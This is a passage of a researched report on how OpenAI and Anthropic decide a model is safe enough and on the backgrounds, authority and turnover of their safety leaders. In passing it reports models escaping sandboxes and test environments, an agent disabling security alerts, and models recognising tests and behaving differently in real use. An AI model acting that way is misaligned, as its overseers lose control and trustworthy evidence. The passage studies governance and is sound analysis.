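# Who leads safety at AI developers: leaders' backgrounds, separate authority and independent review

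## How an AI developer decides that a model is safe enough

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such systems can do. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before one of these companies continues a training run, gives a new model to its own staff or sells it to the public, someone has to judge that the model is safe enough for that step. The dangers range from help with biological weapons and cyberattacks to models that act against their developers' intentions. Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, as Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

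A developer's safety leader runs the teams that test its models for danger and build the safeguards. How much that person can change depends on their safety authority, which is the power to delay, restrict or stop a model's training, internal use or release on safety grounds. Product authority is the power to decide what the company builds and when to release it, and it belongs to the people responsible for launches, use and revenue.

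OpenAI has published its procedure in two overlapping documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers severe risks, sets out who reviews, who recommends and who decides. It mostly concerns release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves between the stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

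Those thresholds apply to biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a model at the Critical threshold would create an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model needs safeguards before release at the High threshold, and during development as well at the Critical threshold.

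### From training run to release

Safety staff run the tests and write up the results. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, reviews risk findings and safeguards and makes recommendations to management. OpenAI Leadership, which in the framework means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts the remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees these decisions. On paper, the board can reverse them, but the Safety Advisory Group cannot veto them, because leadership may decide without it.

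Astra is a useful example of the stages because it was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical threshold. OpenAI made its main decisions about Astra in August and September 2026, before it published the three-stage scheme, and was tightening its rules while making them.

In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests a model inside sandboxes, computing environments isolated from other systems. The company relies on containment because it does not yet trust the model's alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. Models in training get no live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Two escapes explain the caution. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured part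 of the network, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese press account of the November post.

Much of the evidence at this stage comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Monitoring systems flag actions that look misaligned, and OpenAI's staff track these flags across training steps. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that this record informs decisions to continue, modify or pause a training run.

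In September, OpenAI took the position in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case assesses one system, whereas a framework is a company's policy for all its models, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", and its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

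Who decides on a model in research is less clear than who decides on a release. OpenAI writes in the November post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so someone has to choose which ones the group sees. The framework is stricter for a Critical model, requiring OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The gap matters more than it did when release was the main worry. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. In August, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its research environments, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The Free Press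 Journal reported that many Astra-related workloads stayed on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.

Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for practical work. They may give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. Daily use also produces evidence that the tests did not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations. In another case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications.

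The framework applies to an agent used only by employees if the agent is a substantial advance in capability. In that case, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and the board may reverse the decision, as with a public release. For other models, the November post still requires a safety review but again makes the group's involvement optional ("may").

The framework describes the process for external deployment most explicitly. Every model it covers goes through automated evaluations, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a "deep dive", which might mean laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model do harm. A Safeguards Report then describes how severe harm could occur, the protections against each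 possibility, how well those protections work and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It sends its recommendation to leadership, who make the final decision.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and strengthened the safeguards, and it planned to open the most advanced cyber capabilities only to a group of testers at first, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated*. OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

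### What the tests leave open

People have to use judgement at several points in the procedure, even though it can look like a series of measurements followed by a final sign-off. Their choices can decide the outcome.

OpenAI concedes that it cannot put a model in every situation it might meet, so someone must choose which tests to run. Its fixed evaluations often start from a failure that somebody has already noticed, so they are weakest at finding new ones. To look for new failures, the company has AI agents probe a model and adapt their attempts as they go. Models may also recognise that they are in a test. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might fear the opposite. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was of some use for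 comparing models, but much less for predicting how often any one of them would misbehave. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet regulatory obligations, also lists outside research, market analyses and expert consultation among its sources. No formula combines all this evidence. The Safety Advisory Group also decides whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model when that is unclear.

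Thresholds also leave room for judgment. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores in advance, but it also relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. One test for Critical cyber capability is whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, and reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened". OpenAI first said that Astra might reach this level, then gathered more evidence and concluded that it did. The company also treats any single measurement of capability as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of a model. This is a reason to leave a margin, but the framework doesn't specify how large it should be.

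OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it attaches no number to "sufficiently". The Safety Advisory Group weighs the model's capability, the measured strength of the protections and the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, that overall risk does not meaningfully rise and that it stays more protective than the rival. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would be adequate for Critical models, and it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when Astra was already in development. The company therefore seems to have worked out the standard and judged a model against it in the same few months. That may have been unavoidable with a new kind of capability, but it relies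 heavily on the judgment of the people doing both.

Developers must also decide how long to test a model. Rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and no result shows that testers have looked long enough. Deadlines, rivals and revenue create production pressure to spend less time on safety. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said of the work the company held up in August that staff would have to wait until the training runs met its requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there", as Business Today reported in *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Anthropic later chose to delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies, as Mathur reported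 in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay.

### Expertise, authority, reporting line and independence

People arguing about who should make these judgements often confuse four things. Expertise is the knowledge needed to read the evidence. Formal authority is a recognised right to decide, and the kind discussed here is safety authority. A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's goals, pay and tenure. Independence means that a person does not answer to those whose work they judge, and an independent review is a safety judgement by people who are independent in this sense.

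A safety lead can have expertise without authority or independence. For example, a developer might hire a virologist who spent fifteen years running high-containment laboratories and put her in charge of testing for biological risk. She would lack authority if she only wrote reports for others to act on. She would lack independence if she reported to people who wanted to release the model and the head of product set her goals and bonus.

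Suppose the company moves her to cybersecurity and requires her signature before any model is released. She can now veto a release, but she cannot assess the questions she is deciding, and the head of product still sets her pay. Suppose instead that the company removes her veto and has a board committee set her pay. Her reporting line no longer runs through product, but she cannot stop anything, and if she reviews protections she helped design, she is judging her own work. Finally, suppose she resigns and joins an outside firm that inspects the developer's cyber safeguards. She no longer reports to anyone whose work she judges, but she still does not know the field, cannot block a release, and has no place in the company's chain of command.

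Real posts do not separate the four so neatly. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the duties included running capability evaluations, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed more safeguards or restrictions on deployment. Under the framework, however, the chief executive makes the final decision unless he or she delegates it.

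An external assessor, an outside organisation that a developer allows to test its models or inspect its safety practice, may be only partly independent of that developer. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro, in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, reported that OpenAI had promised them "deep access" to internal models and systems. Apollo will publish its own reports, but OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, and Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of firms but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

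### Grades of safety background

Expertise is the hardest of the four to read off an organisation chart, so critics and defenders of an appointment usually turn to the person's career. A safety background is earlier work whose main task was preventing harm, either in AI safety research or in another hazardous industry. Many careers come close to that without meeting it, and a scale of grades is more use than a yes or no:

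- AI safety research: studying alignment, testing models for dangerous capabilities, or designing ways to monitor and contain them.
- Safety work in another hazardous industry, such as aviation, nuclear power or high-containment biology.
- Trust and safety or security work: stopping people from abusing an online service, or defending computer systems against intruders.
- General machine-learning research: making models more capable, with harm prevention at most a side task.
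- Product management: deciding what to build, for whom and by when.

Only AI safety research and hazardous-industry work count as a safety background in the strict sense, and it is worth always saying which of these a leader has. Trust and safety work and security work are borderline, since their main task is preventing harm, but seldom harm on the scale that the Preparedness Framework addresses. The list runs from the closest match to the most distant and does not rank people by ability. A machine-learning researcher may notice sooner than a nuclear engineer that testers have failed to draw out everything a model can do, while the engineer has probably had more practice at asking what happens when two protections fail together. A security specialist may be more useful than either for keeping a model inside its sandbox.

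OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the members of the Safety Advisory Group as "OpenAI leaders", and *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which the company published on the same day, describes them as "internal safety leaders". Neither phrase describes the members' earlier careers, and the framework lists no qualifications for membership. It does allow the group to consult outside specialists who "may not necessarily be AI experts", which suggests that OpenAI sees a use for more than one kind of expertise.

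Two people can therefore agree on the facts of a safety leader's career and still disagree about the appointment. The virologist qualifies if the post requires safety work in a hazardous industry, but not if it requires AI safety research. A scientist who spent ten years improving reinforcement learning meets neither requirement, yet might be an excellent choice if the post requires only a strong understanding of how models learn. The right requirement depends on the leader's role. If the leader mainly produces evidence for someone else's decision, technical knowledge should probably matter most. If the leader can stop a launch, it seems reasonable to ask as well whether they have ever had to stop something that colleagues badly wanted to go ahead.

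## Who has led safety at the major AI developers

Since 2023, nine people have held the main safety posts at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only one is known to have worked mostly in product management before. More often, the companies promoted researchers they already employed, only some of whom had worked on safety. The pattern may differ at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

### The posts and the people who have held them

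For most of this period OpenAI had two main safety posts. The head of Preparedness ran the team that assessed catastrophic risks from the company's most advanced models. The head of safety systems had a broader job, which under Johannes Heidecke included alignment, rule-based rewards for training and the Preparedness evaluations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). The two jobs overlapped, and the boundary between them is hard to see from outside. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Amelia (Mia) Glaese, and the head of safety systems now reports to her.

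Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Officer. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, to appoint one. Under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, oversees whether the policy has enough resources, and interprets it in unclear cases. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. On paper, the officer has more safety authority than the holder of either OpenAI post, since OpenAI's chief executive can decide alone. But the officer need not run the testing teams, so the role is only partly that of a safety leader.

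| Person | Safety post and dates | Earlier work | Grade of safety background | Other offices at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | OpenAI, head of Preparedness, 2023 to mid-2024 | Directed MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning; co-led its AI Policy Forum | General machine-learning research | MIT professor, on leave |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | OpenAI, head of Preparedness, July 2024 to about March 2025 | In management from 2009 | Not graded | None reported |
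| Lilian Weng | OpenAI, head of safety systems, until 2024 | Not established | Not graded | None reported |
| Johannes Heidecke | OpenAI, head of safety systems, 2024 to July 2026 | Safety analyst at OpenAI from 2021 | AI safety research | None reported |
| Dylan Scandinaro | OpenAI, head of Preparedness, February to July 2026 | Product manager at Google DeepMind; technical staff at Anthropic | Mainly product management, with about nine months reported as AI safety work | None reported |
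| Mia Glaese | OpenAI, vice president of research and safety, from July 2026 | Head of alignment and vice president of research at OpenAI | AI safety research | Leads research in the same post |
| Saachi Jain | OpenAI, interim head of safety systems, from July 2026 | Led safety teams at OpenAI | Probably AI safety research | None reported |
| Sam McCandlish | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer, about September 2023 to October 2024 | Theoretical physicist; co-founder of Anthropic | General machine-learning research | Chief technology officer |
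| Jared Kaplan | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer, from October 2024 | Physicist; research consultant to OpenAI; co-founder of Anthropic | General machine-learning research, with some AI safety research | Chief science officer |

Kaplan is probably still Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic announced his appointment in October 2024, and in 2026 thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the chief science officer as one of the people who can block a big advance in capability. The policy gives that power to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which suggests that Kaplan still held both posts.

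Press accounts sometimes get these titles wrong. When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and published an essay criticising its culture, some outlets called him the head of safety systems, which was Jain's post. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, more accurately says that he led transparency work on the safety team. Infobae adds that he led the writing of the safety reports accompanying each major release. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) calls Madry a former head of safety who resigned his post in May 2026. A reader could easily conclude that he ran safety until then, but he had given up Preparedness almost two years earlier.

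OpenAI made Jain interim head in July while it looked for a permanent successor to Heidecke. By 18 August a spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI may have ended its search by then, or the spokesperson may just have left out "interim".

### How many lacked a safety background

Two of the seven people whose careers can be graded, Madry and McCandlish, had no safety background in the strict sense when they took up their posts.

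Madry came to OpenAI from academic machine learning and had also worked on AI policy. A centre for "deployable" machine learning may well have studied how to make models reliable, so he could arguably be placed nearer to AI safety research than he is in the table. Still, Infobae mentions no earlier job whose main task was preventing harm. McCandlish took a doctorate in theoretical physics at Stanford in 2017 and then did postdoctoral research at Boston University, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). He was Anthropic's chief technology officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer at the same time, so the person responsible for carrying out the safety policy also had a leading part in building the models.

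Kaplan's background is harder to classify. He too trained as a physicist. His capability research includes work on GPT-3 and the programming system Codex as a consultant to OpenAI, and work with Dario Amodei on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as developers add data and computing power. But Expansión also credits him with developing Constitutional AI, an alignment method that trains a model to follow written principles so that it depends less on human corrections. He did that work before he became Responsible Scaling Officer. Whether he has a safety background depends on whether a substantial contribution is enough or whether safety has to have been his main work.

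OpenAI promoted Heidecke, Glaese and Jain from within. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Heidecke joined OpenAI as an AI safety analyst, Glaese had been its head of alignment, and Jain had led safety teams there.

That leaves Weng and Quiñonero Candela. Weng preceded Heidecke and left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, but this doesn't show what work she did before she took the post. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that Quiñonero Candela wrote, on leaving Preparedness, that he had first moved into management in 2009 and had not contributed code for 11 years. This doesn't show how much of his management career, if any, involved safety work.

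Two of the seven therefore do not meet the requirement. If a safety leader must have spent most of an earlier career on safety, Kaplan and Scandinaro do not meet it either, which makes four. According to published accounts of their careers, none of the seven has experience in another hazardous industry.

The two clearest cases date from 2023, when Anthropic had just created its post and OpenAI had just formed its Preparedness team. Later appointees generally had more safety experience, perhaps because the companies had by then employed safety staff long enough to promote some of them. But seven careers are too few to establish a trend, and the two ungraded ones could change this pattern.

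People outside these posts also make decisions about safety. In early 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from public release because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and gave more than 50 organisations access to strengthen their defences. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) attributes that decision to Anthropic Labs, a unit for experimental products, and reports that the unit's two leaders, Mike Krieger and Ben Mann, oversaw the restricted release. Krieger co-founded Instagram and is Anthropic's former chief product officer. Mann had worked as a product engineer with a focus on alignment and preventing harm. Krieger, whose product career is much longer than Scandinaro's, helped run this unusually cautious release without a safety title and received much less attention than Scandinaro did.

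### The Scandinaro appointment

OpenAI was still advertising for a head of preparedness in late December 2025, at a base salary of up to $555,000, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness'* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 3 February 2026 that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job, according to *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026).

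Mint based its account of Scandinaro's career on his LinkedIn profile. He was a product manager at Google DeepMind from September 2022 to May 2025, working on synthetic data (training material generated by computers rather than people) for Google's Gemini models. He then spent about nine months on Anthropic's technical staff, until February 2026, before joining OpenAI. He had earlier worked at companies including the data-analysis software maker Palantir, the game-development software maker Unity Technologies, and Everyday Robots.

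The nine months at Anthropic matter most for his grade, but little about them is public. His title, "member of technical staff", could cover many kinds of work. Tang reported that Scandinaro had been listed as belonging to an AI safety team, and The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* also states that he worked on AI safety there. Neither describes a project, paper or safeguard he was responsible for. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* calls him a "veteran", which is generous for nine months. Some of his reputation may have come from Anthropic's, since Tang and The Decoder both remarked that the company was known for taking safety seriously.

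Altman gave reasons for the appointment but said little about Scandinaro's qualifications or what set him apart from the other candidates. He expected OpenAI to be working with "extremely powerful models soon" and to need safeguards to match. He called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role", and wrote that he would sleep better and looked forward to working with him on changes across the entire company. This praise is some evidence of Scandinaro's suitability, because Altman had met the candidates and outsiders had not. But Altman was defending his own choice, and Scandinaro would be advising him on decisions that Altman could make alone.

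Scandinaro wrote on the same day that advanced AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm". This shows that he took the danger seriously, which has some value in a safety leader, but it doesn't show that he had experience reducing such risks.

Whether he counts as a safety appointee or a product appointee depends on the experience required. If any AI safety work is enough, he qualifies, provided the accounts of his Anthropic team are right. If the requirement is several years of AI safety research, he falls well short. He also lacks experience in another hazardous industry, unless his time at the robotics company involved physical safety, and nothing in Mint suggests it did. It is less clear whether he would meet a requirement for general machine-learning research. His work on synthetic data would have taught him something about how developers give models new abilities, but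 he did it as a product manager, and a product manager may direct technical work without doing the research.

The choice is partly defensible because much of the work that OpenAI advertised involves getting specialists in biology, cybersecurity and machine learning to deliver evidence in time for a decision. An experienced product manager may do that better than a researcher who has never run anything large. Altman's remark about changing the whole company also suggests a need for management experience. The case is weaker for threshold decisions, where somebody has to recognise that the specialists' evidence is inadequate. There is no public evidence of how Scandinaro handled such a judgement at Anthropic or in his months at OpenAI.

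He did not stay in the post for long. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk. The Next Web published the story without first asking OpenAI for comment. An OpenAI spokesperson then denied it, telling The Next Web that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

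The two accounts disagree about whether a team called Preparedness survives, but in both the work is divided by subject among senior staff. The spokesperson's statement mentions no head of Preparedness. The Next Web reported that Scandinaro had stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of recursively self-improving AI, which is only one of the framework's three risk areas, so his brief had become much narrower. It is unclear whether he is the research leader for that area or has some other role.

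### Madry's reassignment and return

Madry is the only one of these leaders to have left OpenAI and come back. In mid-2024 the company moved him from Preparedness to a role centred on AI reasoning, and other Preparedness researchers left soon afterwards, according to Mint. Reasoning research usually aims to make models more capable, so the person in charge of assessing catastrophic risk was now doing work that could increase it. OpenAI had hired Madry from a machine-learning centre, so it may have moved him because the new role suited him better, not because it valued Preparedness less.

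He left in May 2026 to work on how businesses could use AI to understand information and make decisions. On 19 October he announced that he was returning and that his departure had turned out to be "more of a sabbatical". He said that when he left, he had thought making AI more useful to people was most important, but that progress had since entered "a different regime" and safety had to become a central priority.

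Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked Madry to come back. La Nación reported that Pachocki wanted help with the pace and implications of AI progress and how they should affect the strategy of OpenAI and the wider industry. Altman described the task in terms of safety and security, and praised Madry's skills. Infobae noted that neither Madry nor Pachocki gave Madry's formal title. Running Preparedness has given Madry a safety background that he lacked in 2023, but he seems to have returned as an adviser on strategy, and there is no sign that he has authority over the safety teams.

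### Tenure and vacancies

The post of head of Preparedness at OpenAI has changed hands every few months, and even a leader with the right background can do little with such frequent turnover.

| Post | Holder | Approximate time in post |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, head of Preparedness | Madry | 6 to 14 months |
| | Quiñonero Candela | 8 months |
| | No known head | 10 months |
| | Scandinaro | Just under 6 months |
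| | No known head | Since August 2026 |
| OpenAI, head of safety systems | Heidecke | 2 years |
| | Jain | 4 months by November 2026 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | McCandlish | Up to 13 months |
| | Kaplan | 25 months by November 2026 |

Some of these figures are estimates. When Madry left OpenAI in May 2026, he said he had been there almost three years, so he can't have started much before the summer of 2023. Quiñonero Candela took over his safety role in July 2024. The Next Web gives Scandinaro's term as around five months, although 3 February to the end of July is closer to six. McCandlish can't have started before 19 September 2023, when the first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect according to Anthropic (2026), and his successor took over on 15 October 2024.

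OpenAI therefore had no known head of Preparedness for about ten of the 25 months between Madry's reassignment and the end of July 2026. The gap began around April 2025, when OpenAI published its current Preparedness Framework, so the work governed by the framework had no permanent head for the first few months. All three heads left the post for other work at OpenAI. Quiñonero Candela, for example, became what he called an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. OpenAI kept some of their knowledge, but none of them stayed in the post long enough to follow a policy from its drafting through several generations of models.

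The turnover in OpenAI's safety leadership was particularly awkward in 2026. When the company placed Astra at the Critical threshold on 1 September, Scandinaro had moved to his narrower brief and Madry had left the company. Heidecke, who had provided most of the continuity, had also gone, and Jain had been interim head for less than two months. She and Glaese both knew OpenAI's safety work from the inside, which must have helped. OpenAI still made a cautious decision on Astra, but the people in charge of safety were new to their posts when they made this unprecedented judgement.

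OpenAI has closed or reorganised other safety teams. Superalignment, which it announced in 2023 with a promise of 20% of the company's computing power, ended in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. AGI Readiness followed in October 2024, when Miles Brundage resigned. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment after 16 months and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. He had left the company by August. The Next Web called Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI had taken apart, but that count omits Mission Alignment. Preparedness would be the fourth, if the Financial Times is right that OpenAI disbanded that team.

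OpenAI has also lost leaders outside safety. Twelve executives, including senior people in operations and sales, had left in 2026 by mid-August, according to a Business Insider count that The Next Web cited. The short tenures of its safety leaders may therefore reflect frequent reorganisation rather than reluctance to keep them, though the safety work loses much the same continuity either way.

Anthropic has had no known gap between officers, and Kaplan has served longer than any head of Preparedness, probably in part because the company has given the post only to co-founders. Observer reported that all seven co-founders were still at Anthropic in April 2026. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Kaplan and McCandlish also belong to the founders' company that is to hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters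 once Anthropic lists its shares. That influence makes them harder to move aside than an employee hired for the job.

Both men have combined the post with another senior office, so neither could give it all his time. Anthropic seems to have noticed the problem. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which named Kaplan the officer, also advertised for a separate Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the many teams that had to comply with the policy. In the same announcement, Anthropic disclosed some small lapses from McCandlish's year, such as a set of evaluations that staff finished three days late, and judged that they had posed minimal risk.

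## Whether a leader's background changes safety decisions

Madry and McCandlish had no safety background when they took up their posts, and Scandinaro had little. This matters only if people with different careers would have made different decisions. No controlled study of AI developers has tested that, and there are probably too few leaders and major launches for one to do so. But researchers have compared leaders with different careers in hospitals and banks, and there are plausible reasons to expect a difference. The evidence suggests that expertise helps leaders recognise a problem, but it gives much less reason to think that expertise makes them more willing to stop a launch.

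### What a safety background could add

Test results are often ambiguous, and an experienced reader may learn more from them. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. A leader can't judge from that figure alone whether to worry. Someone who had run such tests would want to know how close the model came to escaping, whether escaping would have helped it finish its task, whether it hid what it was doing and how often the previous model had tried. A leader without that experience could ask a specialist, but would first have to notice that the figure needed explaining, and would have to choose between specialists if they disagreed.

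A missing test is even harder to notice, because a report on a model lists the results that staff obtained. David Robinson, OpenAI's former transparency lead, has warned that models may recognise an alignment test, aim for a good score and behave differently in real use (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). A leader who knows this problem well might ask for tests that look more like ordinary work, or give less weight to a clean result. But experience doesn't guarantee that problems are found early. OpenAI has many safety specialists, and they still found some failures of its long-running model only after employees had started using it.

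Safety leaders also hire the people who choose the tests. A leader who has done the research can probably tell a good candidate from one who merely talks well, and will know whom to ask for an honest reference. The effects of good or bad hiring take time to appear but can outlast the leader. This may matter a lot at OpenAI, where no head of Preparedness has stayed much longer than a year.

Staff may also be more willing to bring bad news to someone who will understand it. A researcher with a worrying but incomplete result may well wait until it is solid before mentioning it if the boss is likely to misread it. This kind of credibility doesn't depend on a job title. In *Medical leaders or masters?*, Berghout, Fabbricotti and colleagues (2017) reviewed 34 articles on doctors who lead in hospitals, some in formal management posts and others informally in daily practice. Both groups had to balance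 management against medicine. A respected alignment researcher could similarly influence colleagues without holding a safety post. A promotion would give that researcher authority, but also budgets and deadlines to defend.

The link between background and willingness to object is the most speculative. A person who has spent years preventing harm may see objecting as a normal part of the job, and may have done it before. They may also find it easier to get another safety job if they lose this one for objecting, whereas a product manager's next employer is likely to ask what they launched. But people can also get used to risk, and someone who has approved a dozen releases without a disaster may approve the next one too readily.

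Robinson's career shows that this habituation is not inevitable. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, and he became more worried. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought the company was moving so fast that changing its thinking from inside was next to impossible. He knew the subject and was willing to object, but he had no power to stop a launch.

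The kind of safety background also matters. An air-accident investigator would struggle to interpret the 1.5% figure, but might be very good at asking what nobody had tested, and might have years of practice giving unwelcome news to people on a deadline. An alignment researcher could interpret the figure easily, but might never have had to tell a colleague to cancel anything.

### The case for an outsider

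A leader from product management or general engineering also has advantages, some of them large. Much of a safety leader's work is organisational. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's head of safety already has specialists to consult in each main risk area. Those specialists may need computing time, contractors, laboratory access and a decision about which of their requests comes first. Evidence can inform a launch decision only if it arrives before the launch, so an experienced manager who gets a biological study started three weeks earlier may do more for safety than a fine researcher who would have designed the study slightly better.

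Product experience can also help a leader get safeguards built, because many safeguards are product features, such as identity checks, usage limits, account monitoring and staged access. A former product manager will know which engineers have to do the work and when it has to enter the schedule, and may be able to tell a real technical obstacle from a reluctance to rewrite something. Krieger, a former product chief, brought this kind of experience to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, which he helped to run. However, a leader who understands the product team's problems so well may also sympathise too readily with its deadlines.

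Specialists, too, can miss risks, because they tend to look for the failures they have studied. An alignment researcher might concentrate on deception and pay too little attention to ordinary network security. One of OpenAI's escapes in 2026 happened through a misconfigured part of its network. An outsider has no favourite theory of what will go wrong, and no reputation that depends on a particular test or safeguard. But companies can release most software with flaws and fix it later, and product managers who have built their careers on that approach will probably find it hard to give up.

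These advantages matter most when the leader gathers evidence for someone else's decision, and less when the leader also decides whether the evidence is good enough. A company could appoint a strong manager and give him or her expert deputies, but this only works if the manager passes on the deputies' objections without softening them. If a deputy writes that a safeguard will probably fail and the manager's summary calls it "an area for further work", whoever makes the decision won't learn that the deputy expected it to fail.

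### An invented example of skill under pressure

Signal detection theory separates two factors that affect a person's judgement: how well they can tell danger from safety (discrimination) and how much evidence they need before raising the alarm (the threshold). This threshold is unrelated to the capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose a developer considers 100 releases, of which 10 are unsafe. An expert reviewer stops 9 of the unsafe releases and wrongly stops 9 of the 90 safe ones. A novice also wrongly stops 9 safe releases but catches only 6 unsafe ones. The developer then pressures the expert to ship. The expert can still tell unsafe releases from safe ones just as well, but now wants stronger evidence before objecting, and so catches only 6 unsafe releases and wrongly stops about 1 safe one.

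The usual measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(share of unsafe releases stopped) − z(share of safe releases stopped)

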